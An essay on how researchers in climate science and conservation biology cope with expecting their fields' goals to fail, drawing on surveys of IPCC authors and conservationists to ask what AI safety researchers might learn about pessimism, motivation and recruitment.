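# Climate science and conservation biology as precedents for research under expected failure

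## Crisis disciplines, and the question AI safety puts to them

Conservation biology is the science of preserving species and ecosystems. Climate science is the study of how the Earth's climate works and how human activity changes it. Researchers in both fields have spent decades on problems that many of them expect governments and industries to handle badly.

AI safety, the much younger effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, now faces a similar predicament. Some of its researchers think that alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, will probably fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, said so starkly in his 2022 post "Death with Dignity". Others worry that such statements drive people away from the work. AI safety is too young to have much evidence on whether they do, so it makes sense to look at fields where researchers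 have had bleak expectations for longer.

### Soulé's definition

In *What is Conservation Biology?* (1985), the biologist Michael Soulé called his field a crisis discipline, meaning that its members must act before they know all the facts. He wrote that conservation biology is to ecology what surgery is to physiology and war is to political science. A surgeon with a bleeding patient cannot wait for another experiment the way a physiologist can. Soulé concluded that such work is partly an art and needs intuition as well as information.

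His example came from Western New Guinea, where logging and resettlement were moving so fast that the Indonesian government hurried to set up a system of national parks. No biologist had ever visited two of the largest proposed areas. Scientists thought these areas probably held species found nowhere else, and later expeditions proved them right. The government fixed the boundaries in 1981, and by 1985 development had ruled out all but minor adjustments.

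Acting early can also mean acting wrongly. A US Fish and Wildlife Service strategy permits killing 470,900 barred owls over thirty years to try to save the northern spotted owl, which the barred owl is outcompeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* (2016) uses the case to illustrate a choice between two errors. The Service could kill the owls and save nothing, or spare them and lose a species that the killing would have saved. By custom, scientists guard mainly against false positives, claiming an effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. That custom is not obviously right when a missed effect may mean an extinction.

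Crisis disciplines existed before Soulé named them. In *Confronting Collapse*, the historian Michael Egan (2015) places them within what he calls survival science, the post-war research on fallout, mercury and synthetic chemicals that scientists did quickly, and often incompletely, because regulators needed answers. He borrows historian Jerome Ravetz's description of science in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". AI safety fits that description about as well as conservation does.

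Surgery is a worse comparison for conservation biology now than it was in 1985, because an operation ends, while a conservation biologist may have to bear bad odds for a whole career. The ecologist Marco Malavasi (2025), in *Beyond crisis and grief*, points out that Hippocratic doctors used "crisis" for the moment in an illness that decided whether the patient lived or died. After forty years, biodiversity loss looks more like a chronic condition.

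Soulé also included values in his account of the field. He proposed that the diversity of organisms is good and that untimely extinction is bad, and he conceded that nobody can test or prove the first of these. These postulates determine what counts as failure, and not everyone accepts them. Peter Kareiva and Michelle Marvier, whose position is called new conservationism, would manage ecosystems for what they provide to people. A wetland that has lost some of its native species but still protects the town behind it is a failure by Soulé's standard and perhaps a fair success by theirs. Daniel Doak and colleagues replied that there is little evidence that their approach works. How much failure a conservationist expects therefore depends partly on her goal.

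### How far climate science fits

Writers often call climate science a crisis discipline too. *Reply to Cheong and Jones* (Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom, 2021) lists it beside conservation ecology, and a news item from the Santa Fe Institute adds medicine. These are passing mentions in arguments that the study of collective behaviour should become a crisis discipline, but the label is easy to justify. Carbon dioxide accumulates while research goes on, so governments must set policy before scientists have settled exactly how much warming a given amount of it will cause.

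The label "crisis discipline" fits poorly with what climate scientists do with their findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988 to assess the science for governments, holds as a basic principle that its assessments are "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (IPCC, 2021). Whereas a conservation biologist tells a ministry where to draw the boundary of a park, the panel sets out what is likely to follow from different levels of emissions and leaves the choice to governments. Critics doubt that anyone can keep informing policy separate from prescribing it in practice, but the aspiration has shaped the field. Even the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, who argues in *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?* that scientists have a duty to act as sentinels and raise the alarm about threats ordinary people cannot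 detect, wants them to hold back on matters outside their expertise.

This difference affects what "expecting failure" means. A climate scientist who expects failure usually expects governments to fail, while her own research may go very well. A conservation biologist who runs a breeding programme may also see the programme fail. An alignment researcher can have a more basic doubt about whether anyone will solve the technical problem in time.

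### Why consult the older fields

People were comparing AI safety with climate change well before anyone asked what the comparison could teach about morale. In a personal blog post, *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren notes that both debates centre on a point of no return. The speaker in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, is better placed to compare the fields, having trained in ecology and worked on AI safety since about 2016. The speaker recalls that people working on climate and ecological risk at that time already assumed that disasters were happening and were dealing with them, whereas it still seemed possible that the world might avoid AI disasters.

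Some conservation biologists who trained in the 1980s have since retired, so researchers can ask who stayed in the field and who left. *Personal traits predict conservationists' optimism about outcomes for nature* (Pienkowski, Keane and colleagues, 2022) surveyed conservationists in 144 countries. Governments agreed the Aichi Biodiversity Targets in 2010, and by the 2020 deadline the world had fully met none of them. Researchers can therefore compare what conservationists expected with what happened, and study how the disappointment affected them. AI safety has much less of this kind of record.

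### Three beliefs that people run together

People who talk about doom tend to combine three beliefs: that the field will miss its target, that the outcome will be very bad, and that nothing one does matters. These beliefs are logically separate and should affect a career differently.

Climate researchers use "doomism" to mean the belief that it is too late for action to make a worthwhile difference. A scientist can expect the world to miss a climate target without believing this. She can be certain that the world will overshoot the target of 1.5 °C of global warming and still think that life at 1.7 °C will be tolerable for most people. She can also expect something much worse, say 3 °C, and believe that her work matters a great deal because 2.9 °C would do less harm.

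The Aichi targets are a real example of this. Governments missed them, but Pienkowski and colleagues judge from earlier studies of extinctions and of the world's hoofed mammals that the state of nature would almost certainly be worse without conservation. Soulé had made a similar point at the start of the field. He ended his 1985 article by granting that conservation biology could not return the biosphere to its former condition, but said that people could change the rate of loss and that small changes in rates have large effects over long periods.

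Suppose a region has 1,000 species and loses 2% of those remaining every decade. After 500 years, about 364 are left. If conservationists cut the loss by a tenth, to 1.8% a decade, about 403 are left. The region loses most of its species either way, but about 39 more survive because of the conservationists' work.

In AI safety the first two beliefs are much closer together. Yudkowsky thinks that a failure of alignment would kill everyone, so for him missing the target and disaster are the same event. On this view there is no equivalent of 2.9 °C of warming. Effort can change only the probability of disaster, but that does not make it futile. Even an optimist can think effort is futile, since someone who is sure that alignment will turn out fine whatever she does has as little reason to work on it as someone who is sure that it is hopeless.

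### Why a pessimist might stay

Psychologists have a simple theory of how expectations affect effort, the expectancy-value model. On this theory people are more likely to pursue a goal the more they value it and the more likely they think success is. In the plainest version the two quantities multiply:

motivation = value of the goal × believed chance of success

Suppose someone values one goal at 100, in arbitrary units, and another at 8. The first has a 5% chance of success and the second a 50% chance. The expected value of the first is 100 × 0.05 = 5, and that of the second is 8 × 0.5 = 4. She will therefore choose the first, and she is right to, even though she expects it to fail nineteen times in twenty.

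But the two goals tie if the chance of the first falls to 4%, and at 3% she should switch. Two colleagues who care equally about the outcome, but whose estimates differ by two percentage points, can therefore end up in different careers. Pessimism still reduces motivation in this model. For any one goal, a fall in the believed chance of success from 50% to 5% cuts motivation to a tenth. The pessimist stays only because she values the goal so much more than her alternatives.

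Pienkowski and colleagues surveyed conservationists, many of whom expected the main goals for nature to go unmet. They suggest that conservationists may carry on anyway because they value nature so much. This is a conjecture, since the survey did not measure motivation or behaviour and they found no earlier study that tested the link among conservationists.

The calculation above is a flawed guide to what one person should do, because it counts the whole goal as her achievement. She should instead compare her marginal effect in each field, which is the difference her own work makes. Suppose that joining the first field would raise its chance of success from 5% to 5.1%, and joining the second would raise its chance from 50% to 51%. Her contribution is worth 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 in the first and 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 in the second. The bleaker field is still the better choice, but only the changes in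 probability matter, not the starting levels. If the first field had started at 1% and she could raise it to 1.1%, the answer would be the same. If it had started at 95% and she could not raise it at all, she should go elsewhere.

I think most of the disagreement is about the marginal effect of research, and the overall chance of success is often evidence about that effect. Suppose that safe AI requires both a technical solution and companies willing to use it, and that the chance of companies using it is 10%. A researcher who raises the chance of a solution by one percentage point then raises the chance of success by a tenth of a point. If the chance of companies using it is only 1%, her contribution is a tenth as large, however good her research is. A researcher who is pessimistic for this reason has a sound reason to discount her own work, though she may also have a reason to work on making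 companies willing to use a solution instead.

Conservationists are in a similar position, since they are only one of many groups that decide what happens to nature. Only evidence can settle whether people reason about their own marginal effect or lose heart at the overall odds.

### Optimism and hope

Optimism is the expectation that good things will happen, and psychologists measure two forms of it. Dispositional optimism is a stable tendency to expect good outcomes in life generally. Psychologists usually measure it with the Life Orientation Test-Revised (LOT-R), a short questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. Situational optimism concerns one particular matter. Pienkowski and colleagues measured it by asking respondents about ten conservation outcomes in a country over the next decade, and then about the local goals that mattered most to them. The answers can differ, since a warden may feel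 confident about her own reserve but expect national policy to fail.

People who were more optimistic in general also tended to be more optimistic about conservation, so an expert's gloomy forecast partly reflects the expert's temperament as well as the state of the world. Pienkowski and colleagues also warn that very optimistic people may misjudge risks and waste money on unattainable aims.

Hope differs from optimism. In the psychologist C. R. Snyder's account, it combines the will to reach a goal with the ability to see ways of reaching it. Neither part requires good odds. A researcher who gives her project a 5% chance can have hope without situational optimism if she knows what she will try next and wants to try it. Someone who assumes that others will solve the problem is optimistic but has little hope in Snyder's sense.

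### Where expected failure could act

Expected failure could change a research field at several points, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Expecting failure could affect who enters a field. Students who hear that a problem is hopeless may choose another one, but urgency also attracts people, so the direction of the effect is not obvious in advance. Expecting failure could also affect who stays, as people already in the field wear out or leave. Surveys on this are prone to survivorship bias, because they mostly reach people who have not left.

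Those who stay may produce less, or work on different subjects. Malavasi describes a subtler danger he calls a resignation loop, in which people try one urgent measure after another, watch the decline continue, and come to accept it as inevitable. They keep up the emergency work because it feels safer than attempting something more ambitious and failing. A count of papers or projects would not reveal this problem. Malavasi's argument is conceptual and presents no new data.

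Some researchers may turn from research to advocacy because they think the science is good enough and politics is the main obstacle. The two-part example above shows why this can be a sensible response to pessimism about other people.

Finally, a field may abandon particular cases. In 2000 the biologist E. O. Wilson called conservation biology "the intensive-care ward of ecology", a phrase that Discover quotes from an editor of the field's main journal. Conservationists practise what they call triage: they allocate scarce money partly by the chance of success, so some species get none. Pessimism can then be self-fulfilling, since a species that loses its funding because its chances look poor will have poorer chances the next year.

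## How many researchers in these fields expect failure

Judging by surveys, most researchers in both fields expect their main goals to go unmet. Journalists and academics have surveyed IPCC authors about future warming at least three times since 2021. Each time, most respondents expected warming to exceed the limits in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which governments promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and to aim for 1.5 °C. In a survey of more than 2,000 conservationists, fewer than a quarter thought the world would meet its goals for the state of nature within ten years.

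### Climate scientists

In September 2021 the journal Nature emailed the 233 living authors and review editors of the IPCC's new report on the physical science of climate change, and 92 (about 40%) replied. *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021), Scientific American's reprint of Nature's article, reports the results. Six in ten respondents expected the world to be at least 3 °C warmer by 2100 than before the Industrial Revolution. Just over 20% expected nations to limit warming to 2 °C, and 4% thought they might limit it to 1.5 °C.

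Nature also asked how climate change had affected the scientists' own lives. More than 60% said they felt anxiety, grief or other distress about it, and just under half had reconsidered a major decision such as where to live or whether to have children. The polling company YouGov (2022) later asked 1,000 Americans some of the same questions. Only 35% reported distress, but 18% had reconsidered having children, compared with 17% of the scientists. Age may partly explain this similarity, since many people senior enough to write for the IPCC had presumably decided whether to have children years before.

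Most of the scientists also expected to see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetimes. Scientific American puts the share at nearly 88%, while YouGov puts it at 66%.

Two-thirds of the scientists said they engaged in climate advocacy, compared with a quarter of the Americans. Almost all of the scientists who did had promoted climate science through speeches, publications or videos. A quarter of them had joined a demonstration, or about one in six of all respondents. Nearly three-quarters of respondents wanted the IPCC itself to stay out of advocacy.

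In 2024 the Guardian's Damian Carrington wrote to the 843 senior authors of IPCC reports since 2018 whose contact details he had, and 383 (45%) replied. According to the news site Common Dreams, 77% expected at least 2.5 °C of warming by 2100 and nearly half expected 3 °C or more. Carbon Brief's *World’s top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target* reports that only 6% thought the world would meet the 1.5 °C limit. Carrington wrote that many had described themselves with words like "hopeless" and "broken".

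The most careful of the three surveys is *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, by Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024). They contacted 909 IPCC authors in late 2022, and 211 (23%) completed the survey. Each respondent estimated the highest warming the world would reach by 2100, and the median answer was 2.7 °C. About 86% expected more than 2 °C, and 58% thought there was at least a 50% chance of 3 °C or more.

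That median matches what Climate Action Tracker, a project that follows governments' climate policies, projected for 2100 if countries kept their existing policies. It projected 2.1 °C if countries met all their pledges and targets. The typical IPCC author's answer therefore gave little weight to those pledges. In *Climate experts surveyed for views on future warming* (Lejtenyi, 2024), Damon Matthews, one of the survey's researchers, said that the answers measure what scientists believe and do not predict future warming.

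The same scientists seemed more hopeful when Wynes and colleagues asked when the world would reach net zero, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. The median answer was 2075. In the IPCC's scenarios, reaching net zero by about then corresponds to roughly 2 °C of warming, which is inconsistent with the scientists' median warming estimate. Respondents may have thought that climate models underestimate warming, or that emissions before net zero would be higher than the scenarios assume. Some may not have known how the scenarios link net-zero dates to warming.

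People may also give more optimistic answers when asked about reaching net zero than when asked about maximum warming. If so, part of the pessimism in all three surveys comes from the questions, which all asked about temperature. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody asked these scientists the same question in both a hopeful and a gloomy form.

### What scientists think their colleagues believe

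Wynes and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate their colleagues' average answer to each question, which helps show whether researchers are privately more pessimistic than they believe their field to be. There was little sign of this. The median estimate of colleagues' average answer on expected warming was 2.7 °C, the same as the median of respondents' own answers. Respondents did think their colleagues were slightly more hopeful about net zero, expecting it about five years earlier than they did themselves.

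Individuals were less accurate than the group. Scientists who expected very high warming tended to overestimate what their colleagues expected, and those who expected little warming tended to underestimate it. The rank correlation between a person's own warming estimate and their estimate for colleagues was 0.62, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. Wynes and colleagues read this as a false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their views. Scientists could also be adopting what they take to be the common view. Either way, a scientist at one extreme who speaks to a journalist may be sincerely mistaken about what "the community" thinks.

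Scientists' specialisms made less difference than the researchers had predicted. They expected scientists who work on cutting emissions to be more hopeful than those who study the damage from warming. The median estimate of the chance of reaching 3 °C was indeed lower among the emissions specialists (40%) than among those who study damage (60%), but the groups did not differ significantly on the other three questions.

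### Since the world passed 1.5 °C in a single year

2024 was the first calendar year with average warming above 1.5 °C. The Paris limit concerns longer averages, so one such year does not break it, but the limit is now nearly out of reach. Smith, Sanderson and Sandstad (2025) updated the IPCC's scenarios with recent emissions and observations in *Updated IPCC emissions scenarios no longer limit warming to 1.5°C*, and found that none of them still kept warming below 1.5 °C. According to Common Dreams' *With Planet Set to Overshoot 1.5°C Threshold, Emissions Must Still Be Cut*, the UN Environment Programme called the overshoot inevitable in September 2026 and gave a peak of 1.8 °C as its best case.

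A question about 1.5 °C therefore no longer separates pessimists from optimists. The 4% in 2021 and 6% in 2024 who still expected the world to meet the limit were unusually hopeful, but a scientist who now says that the world will pass it simply agrees with the standard projection.

Climate Action Tracker's 2026 projection of warming under current policies is again 2.7 °C, slightly up from 2.6 °C in recent years (Common Dreams, *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31*, 2026). If IPCC authors still base their expectations on current policy, a new survey should find a median close to the old one.

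No survey seems to have asked yet how many researchers in these fields expect failure. The nearest is a New Scientist poll of IPCC contributors about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The magazine invited nearly 800 people, and 120 (about 15%) replied. SRM360's *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century* reports that two-thirds of respondents expected a country or private group to attempt it on a large scale this century. Yet 64% disagreed that the world should consider it even if warming were certain to pass 2 °C, and only 21% agreed. About a third said that poor progress on emissions had made them more favourable to research on it. Many of these scientists expect governments to miss the target and someone to then try a remedy they oppose.

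A 2026 report from the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker drew on the opinions of 68 climate scientists. Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026) describes their views on the economic damage that warming beyond 2 °C would do, not on how likely such warming is.

### Conservationists

Pienkowski and colleagues surveyed conservationists online in six languages from July 2019 to August 2020. No body like the IPCC keeps a list of the world's conservationists, so they relied on respondents to pass the survey on, a method called snowball sampling. The survey has no response rate because, although 2,341 people responded, nobody knows how many others saw it and ignored it.

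Many respondents thought public support for conservation would grow over the next ten years, but they doubted that this would reduce the pressures on nature. Fewer than a quarter thought the world would meet goals for improving the state of biodiversity, and few were optimistic even about the local goals that mattered most to them.

Their doubts look reasonable so far. In 2022 governments replaced the Aichi targets with 23 new ones for 2030. Countries are falling short on 22 of them, according to a draft UN report described in *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* (Dunne, Dwyer and Chandrasekhar, 2026). The new targets differ from the outcomes in the survey, and the report is not final, but countries will have to change course sharply for the hopeful minority to be right.

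Pienkowski and colleagues found that general optimism about life was among the strongest predictors of how hopeful respondents were. People at the 90th percentile of general optimism scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on optimism about their country's biodiversity than people in the middle. People who worked in conservation practice were more optimistic than academics.

The condition of nature was also linked to optimism, but less consistently. One measure was the Red List Index, which runs from 0, when every species in a country is extinct, to 1, when none is threatened. Respondents thinking of Botswana, which scores 0.97, were 0.37 standard deviations more optimistic than those thinking of New Zealand, which scores 0.62. Most of the other national measures of biodiversity and conservation effort had no clear link with optimism. However, a warden's view may depend on the condition of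 a single forest, which national averages do not describe.

People who had worked in conservation longer were also less optimistic. Those with 5 years' experience were, on average, 0.33 standard deviations more optimistic than those with 25 years. The two groups still overlap considerably. If scores in both are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with 5 years' experience would be more optimistic than one with 25 years about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

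### Young pessimists and old pessimists

Climate science seems to show the reverse pattern. In the Guardian's survey, scientists under 50 were gloomier about warming than their elders.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the two comparisons concern different people. The Guardian split senior IPCC authors by age, and a 45-year-old author may well have worked on climate for twenty years. The conservationists were 37 on average, with 12 years in the field, so most of them would count as young by the Guardian's division. Both results could occur if hope falls during the first 25 years of a career and recovers later among those still in the field. The questions also differed, since the climate scientists were thinking about 2100 and the conservationists about the next ten years.

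If the contrast is real, experience could explain the conservation half of it. Pienkowski and colleagues suggest that people who have watched slow progress for decades have reason to expect more slow progress. A veteran reef scientist wrote in The Conversation about feeling guilty when talking with young colleagues who may spend their careers documenting the end of coral reefs. This is one person's account, and it isn't evidence of how the young colleagues felt.

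Veteran climate scientists have had a more mixed experience. They too have seen governments fail to cut emissions, but they have also seen the worst scenario become less likely, since the IPCC now considers it implausible that emissions will follow the very high path used in many older studies. Warming of 2.7 °C may look like progress to someone who once feared 4 °C or more, while a scientist who started work after the Paris Agreement is more likely to compare it with 1.5 °C. This would be a cohort effect, a difference between generations that persists as they age. This explanation is a guess that no survey has tested.

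A single survey cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of generation. If people who were 60 in 2024 are more hopeful than people of 35, the reason could be that they are older or that they were born around 1964.

Departures from the field could produce either pattern even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 100 climate scientists start work together, and 60 of them expect at least 3 °C of warming. Over the next 25 years, half of those 60 leave, but only a quarter of the other 40 do, so 30 remain in each group. A survey would then find that 60% of newcomers but only 50% of veterans expect at least 3 °C, and readers could easily conclude that experience had made people more optimistic.

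In conservation, the effect of departures on the survey results depends on who leaves. If pessimists leave sooner, the remaining veterans are the more hopeful ones, and individuals must lose more hope over a career than the survey suggests. If the people who leave are those who arrived with the highest hopes and were most disappointed, their departure could explain the entire gap between newcomers and veterans. Pienkowski and colleagues partly guard against this by comparing people with the same general optimism about life. Departures by generally pessimistic or optimistic people should therefore not distort their estimate much, but departures by people who lost faith in conservation in particular still could.

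Temperament may also affect who works in the field. Papworth and colleagues reported in 2019 that conservation professionals had higher than usual dispositional optimism. This finding fits equally well with optimists being more likely to join and pessimists being more likely to leave.

Researchers could settle this by surveying the same people repeatedly, including those who have left the field. Wynes and colleagues designed their survey to be repeated regularly, so climate science may eventually have part of the answer. But IPCC authors change with each round of reports, and a new survey of current authors would miss those who have left.

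### The people who did not answer

Most of the climate scientists contacted by Nature and by Wynes and colleagues did not reply, and neither did just over half of those contacted by the Guardian. The missing answers could change the results a lot. About 55 people in Nature's survey expected at least 3 °C. The share among all 233 contacted could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 141 who did not reply agreed with them, to 84%, if all of them did.

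Neither extreme is likely. A more useful test is how much the scientists who did not respond would have to differ from those who did for the main finding to fail. The last column below shows the share of nonrespondents who would have to hold the same expectation for exactly half of everyone contacted to hold it.

| Survey | Expected warming by 2100 | Share of those who replied | Share of non-respondents needed for half overall |
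|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, 2021 | at least 3 °C | 60% | 44% |
| Guardian, 2024 | at least 2.5 °C | 77% | 28% |
| Wynes and colleagues | more than 2 °C | 86% | 39% |

A majority of IPCC authors very probably expect more than 2 °C of warming. This would be false only if fewer than 39% of the scientists who did not reply expected it, compared with 86% of those who did. Nature's survey result for 3 °C is much less certain, because the majority would disappear if the share expecting it were 16 points lower among those who did not reply.

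Nobody knows whether the scientists who replied were more or less pessimistic than those who didn't. Worried scientists may be keener to answer a journalist's questions, or those who have lost hope may ignore them. Two scientists wrote to Nature to object that its poll measured opinions rather than science. If scientists who share that view mostly declined to reply, the poll overrepresents those who are comfortable voicing opinions, and perhaps those who engage in advocacy.

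Wynes and colleagues reweighted the survey answers to match IPCC authors as a whole by gender, continent and area of work. This barely changed the results, moving the mean year for net zero from 2090 to 2088. Uneven response rates by those three characteristics therefore probably had little effect, but reweighting cannot correct for differences in outlook between people who replied and otherwise similar people who did not.

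The three surveys also drew on largely the same pool of IPCC authors, and some scientists may have answered all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate samples would give.

A more serious gap is that the IPCC's authors are a selected group. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024) explains that governments nominate them, the work is unpaid, and colleagues regard it as an honour. Someone who had concluded that climate science no longer made any difference would have little reason to accept. Scientists who left the field before becoming senior enough to be nominated are missing too. Because of this survivorship bias, the surveys are probably better at measuring how much warming established scientists expect than at finding people who have given up.

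The sample of conservationists is also skewed in other ways. Pienkowski and colleagues report that 88% of their respondents had been to university, 95% answered in English, and only 164 identified as rangers or fieldworkers. Nearly half were academics, who were less optimistic than practitioners, so a sample with more practitioners might have been somewhat more hopeful. The researchers say that their results do not represent the whole sector.

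### Expecting a miss and giving up

The three climate surveys and the conservation survey asked what people expected to happen, not whether action was still worthwhile, so they did not measure doomism. The word "hopeless" in the replies Carrington received does not establish doomism either, because it may describe a feeling, a forecast about 1.5 °C, or a belief that nothing more is worth doing.

The scientists' other answers suggest that doomism is uncommon among them. Two-thirds of Wynes and colleagues' respondents thought the world would reach net zero before 2085, which would require enormous effort by governments. Two-thirds of Nature's respondents engaged in advocacy. People sometimes protest from duty alone, but it would be odd for so many to press for action they thought useless.

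Climate science also gives these researchers a reason to keep working after a missed target. Charles Koven, a climate scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Nature that temperatures should level off soon after people stop emitting greenhouse gases. Researchers had long expected warming to continue for decades afterwards. If Koven is right, each cut in emissions limits the damage, even after the world has passed a target. Joeri Rogelj, who worked on both the survey by Wynes and colleagues and the UN's overshoot report, estimated that every five years of delay adds at least a tenth of a degree to peak warming.

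Reef scientists now argue over the same distinction. Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen (2026), in *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*, accept that climate change gravely threatens reefs but deny that scientists know reefs will collapse worldwide. They warn that overconfident forecasts damage trust in scientists and make conservation less likely.

After asking how much warming a scientist expects, a survey could separate the two beliefs by also asking how much lower that figure would be if governments met their pledges. If two scientists both expected 2.7 °C, one who then answered "half a degree lower" would be a pessimist about governments, and one who answered "no lower" would be close to a doomist. The existing surveys would have counted them as the same.

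## Whether a bleak outlook keeps newcomers away

Surveys of working scientists miss everyone who considered the field and chose something else. Swaisgood and Sheppard (2010), two conservation scientists from San Diego Zoo, argued in *The Culture of Conservation Biologists* that their field had a "continuing culture of hopelessness" that would affect whom universities recruited into it.

### From gloomy talk to a gloomier workforce

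Swaisgood and Sheppard explained the argument more fully four years later in an interview with the environmental news site Mongabay, *Why conservationists need a little hope* (2014). Sheppard recalled a drink with students and young researchers after an international conference. They all thought the research was excellent but complained that most of the talks were bleak. Swaisgood asked readers to imagine a hard-working student who wants to improve the world but finds herself among professionals who keep saying that nothing can be done. She might leave to work on cancer or rescue pets instead. Sheppard feared that the field would then attract mainly pessimists, who would make it gloomier and so attract more pessimists.

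Swaisgood described a loss of recruits, and Sheppard described a change in the kind of recruit. Either could happen without the other. A field with ten applicants for every post could lose half its applicants and still fill all its posts, though perhaps with different people.

Each step of the argument implies something that researchers could look for.

| If this is true | Researchers should find |
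|---|---|
| Conservationists dwell on failure more than the facts warrant | Talks and articles that cover failures out of proportion to successes |
| Students notice this before they choose a career | Students who meet conservationists expecting worse outcomes than similar students who do not |
| Gloom puts off hopeful students more than pessimistic ones | Optimists dropping the subject at a higher rate after hearing bleak accounts |
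| Each intake is more pessimistic than the last | Newcomers' optimism scores falling over the years |
| Pessimistic recruits make the field gloomier | Departments that hired more pessimists becoming bleaker afterwards |

Swaisgood and Sheppard agreed that the facts are bad, which makes it harder to claim that conservationists are gloomier than the facts warrant. William Lidicker's letter responding to their article, *Hope and Realism in Conservation Biology* (2011), listed ten reasons for hope and twenty for despair. Swaisgood and Sheppard's reply, *Reconnecting People to Nature is a Prerequisite for the Future Conservation Agenda* (2011), conceded that there was "more empirical reason for pessimism than hope". They defended hope as necessary because, they argued, people stop trying without it. They mainly complained that conservationists leave out the successes, such as the white rhino's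 recovery from about 50 animals to about 20,000. But if the balance of evidence is as poor as they conceded, an accurate lecture that included such successes could still put students off.

The downward spiral also depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose bad news lowers a field's average optimism by one point on some scale, and each point lost makes the next generation of recruits half a point more pessimistic than they would otherwise have been. The total fall is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points. The decline would continue indefinitely only if each point lost led to the loss of at least one more. Swaisgood and Sheppard did not estimate the strength of this feedback.

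### How optimistic conservationists are

When they made their argument, nobody had measured the general optimism of conservationists. Papworth, Thomas and Turvey (2018), in *Increased dispositional optimism in conservation professionals*, measured it with an online survey from April to October 2017. They recruited just over half of their respondents through Twitter and Facebook, and the rest through two conservation charities, an online article and three talks. Of the 325 people who completed the survey, 264 said they worked in biodiversity conservation, and 171 of these lived in the UK. Everyone took the LOT-R, an optimism questionnaire scored out of 24.

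The UK conservationists averaged 15.22, against 13.54 for a comparison group of 256 other UK residents. The difference of 1.68 points is moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. If the field had been selecting pessimists, one would expect the conservationists to have scored lower than the comparison group.

The comparison group is a weak point. Only 44 people in the original survey were UK residents who did not work in conservation, so Papworth and colleagues added 219 from their separate survey about optimism and gardening, then removed seven with missing answers. Nobody asked those 219 people whether they worked in conservation. The group's average was lower than the 14.7 and 13.9 found in earlier British research. Measured against 14.7, the conservationists' advantage falls from 1.68 points to about 0.5.

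The scores by age are harder to reconcile with Swaisgood and Sheppard's argument, which implies that recent recruits should be the most pessimistic. Conservationists under 30, most of whom must have started work after the 2010 article, averaged 15.40, while people under 30 in the comparison group averaged 12.52. This is the widest gap in any age group. The samples are small, however, with 52 young conservationists and 92 young people in the comparison group.

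Papworth and colleagues also asked people why they had gone into conservation, and 262 answered in their own words. The most common motive was love of something or a connection with it, such as a species or a place (39.3%), followed by interest (19.1%), concern about a particular issue (18.3%), personal experience (17.6%) and the wish to make a difference (15.7%). People could give several motives. Optimists and pessimists gave much the same ones. Optimists mentioned interest slightly more often, but the difference did not meet the strict statistical threshold the researchers had set because they were testing five motives at once.

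### Three ways to end up with optimists

Optimists may be more likely to join, pessimists may be more likely to leave, or the work itself may make people more optimistic. A one-off survey cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not measure how optimistic people were when they arrived.

Early departures could explain the whole 1.68-point gap, but if recruits began with the same spread of scores as the comparison group, at least a fifth of them would have to leave, all from the pessimistic end. That is possible in a field where permanent jobs are scarce. The optimism of working conservationists would then reflect how many of their more pessimistic colleagues had become worn out and left.

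Papworth and colleagues reasoned that if pessimists steadily left the field, people with longer careers would be more optimistic, but they found that this was not the case. Pessimists could still be leaving in their first year or two, which would not produce that pattern, or steady departures could be hidden by a gradual loss of optimism among those who stay. Papworth and colleagues therefore called for a study that measures people's optimism as they enter the field and follows their careers.

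Even that would not fully test the recruitment argument, which is about change over time. Today's conservationists could be more optimistic than gardeners but less optimistic than conservationists were in 1990, when nobody recorded their scores.

### Degrees

If a bleak outlook keeps people away, the number of students might fall as the outlook worsens. The longest American record is the National Center for Education Statistics' *Degrees in agriculture and natural resources conferred by postsecondary institutions* (2022). Its serious limitation is that it counts conservation together with agriculture.

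American universities awarded 26,823 bachelor's degrees in these subjects in 2009–10, the academic year before Swaisgood and Sheppard's article appeared, and 41,925 in 2020–21, an increase of 56%. Doctorates rose by 27% over the same period.

But American higher education was growing too. NCES (2023) also counts master's degrees in all subjects, so readers can calculate the share in agriculture and natural resources.

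| Academic year | Bachelor's degrees in agriculture and natural resources | Master's degrees in the same subjects | Share of all US master's degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 21,886 | 4,150 | 1.37% |
| 1990–91 | 13,363 | 3,402 | 0.99% |
| 2000–01 | 23,766 | 4,431 | 0.94% |
| 2012–13 | 34,304 | 6,601 | 0.88% |
| 2020–21 | 41,925 | 7,404 | 0.85% |

The share of master's degrees has fallen for forty years, which is consistent with Swaisgood and Sheppard's view but may have other causes. The steepest fall came in the 1980s, when a financial crisis hit American farming, and the crisis probably had more to do with it than the mood of ecologists. The later decline may reflect faster growth in subjects such as business or health.

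Since 2015–16, all the growth in bachelor's degrees has come from women, whose number rose by 22% while the number of men fell slightly. A generally bleak outlook does not explain why the trends for men and women differed.

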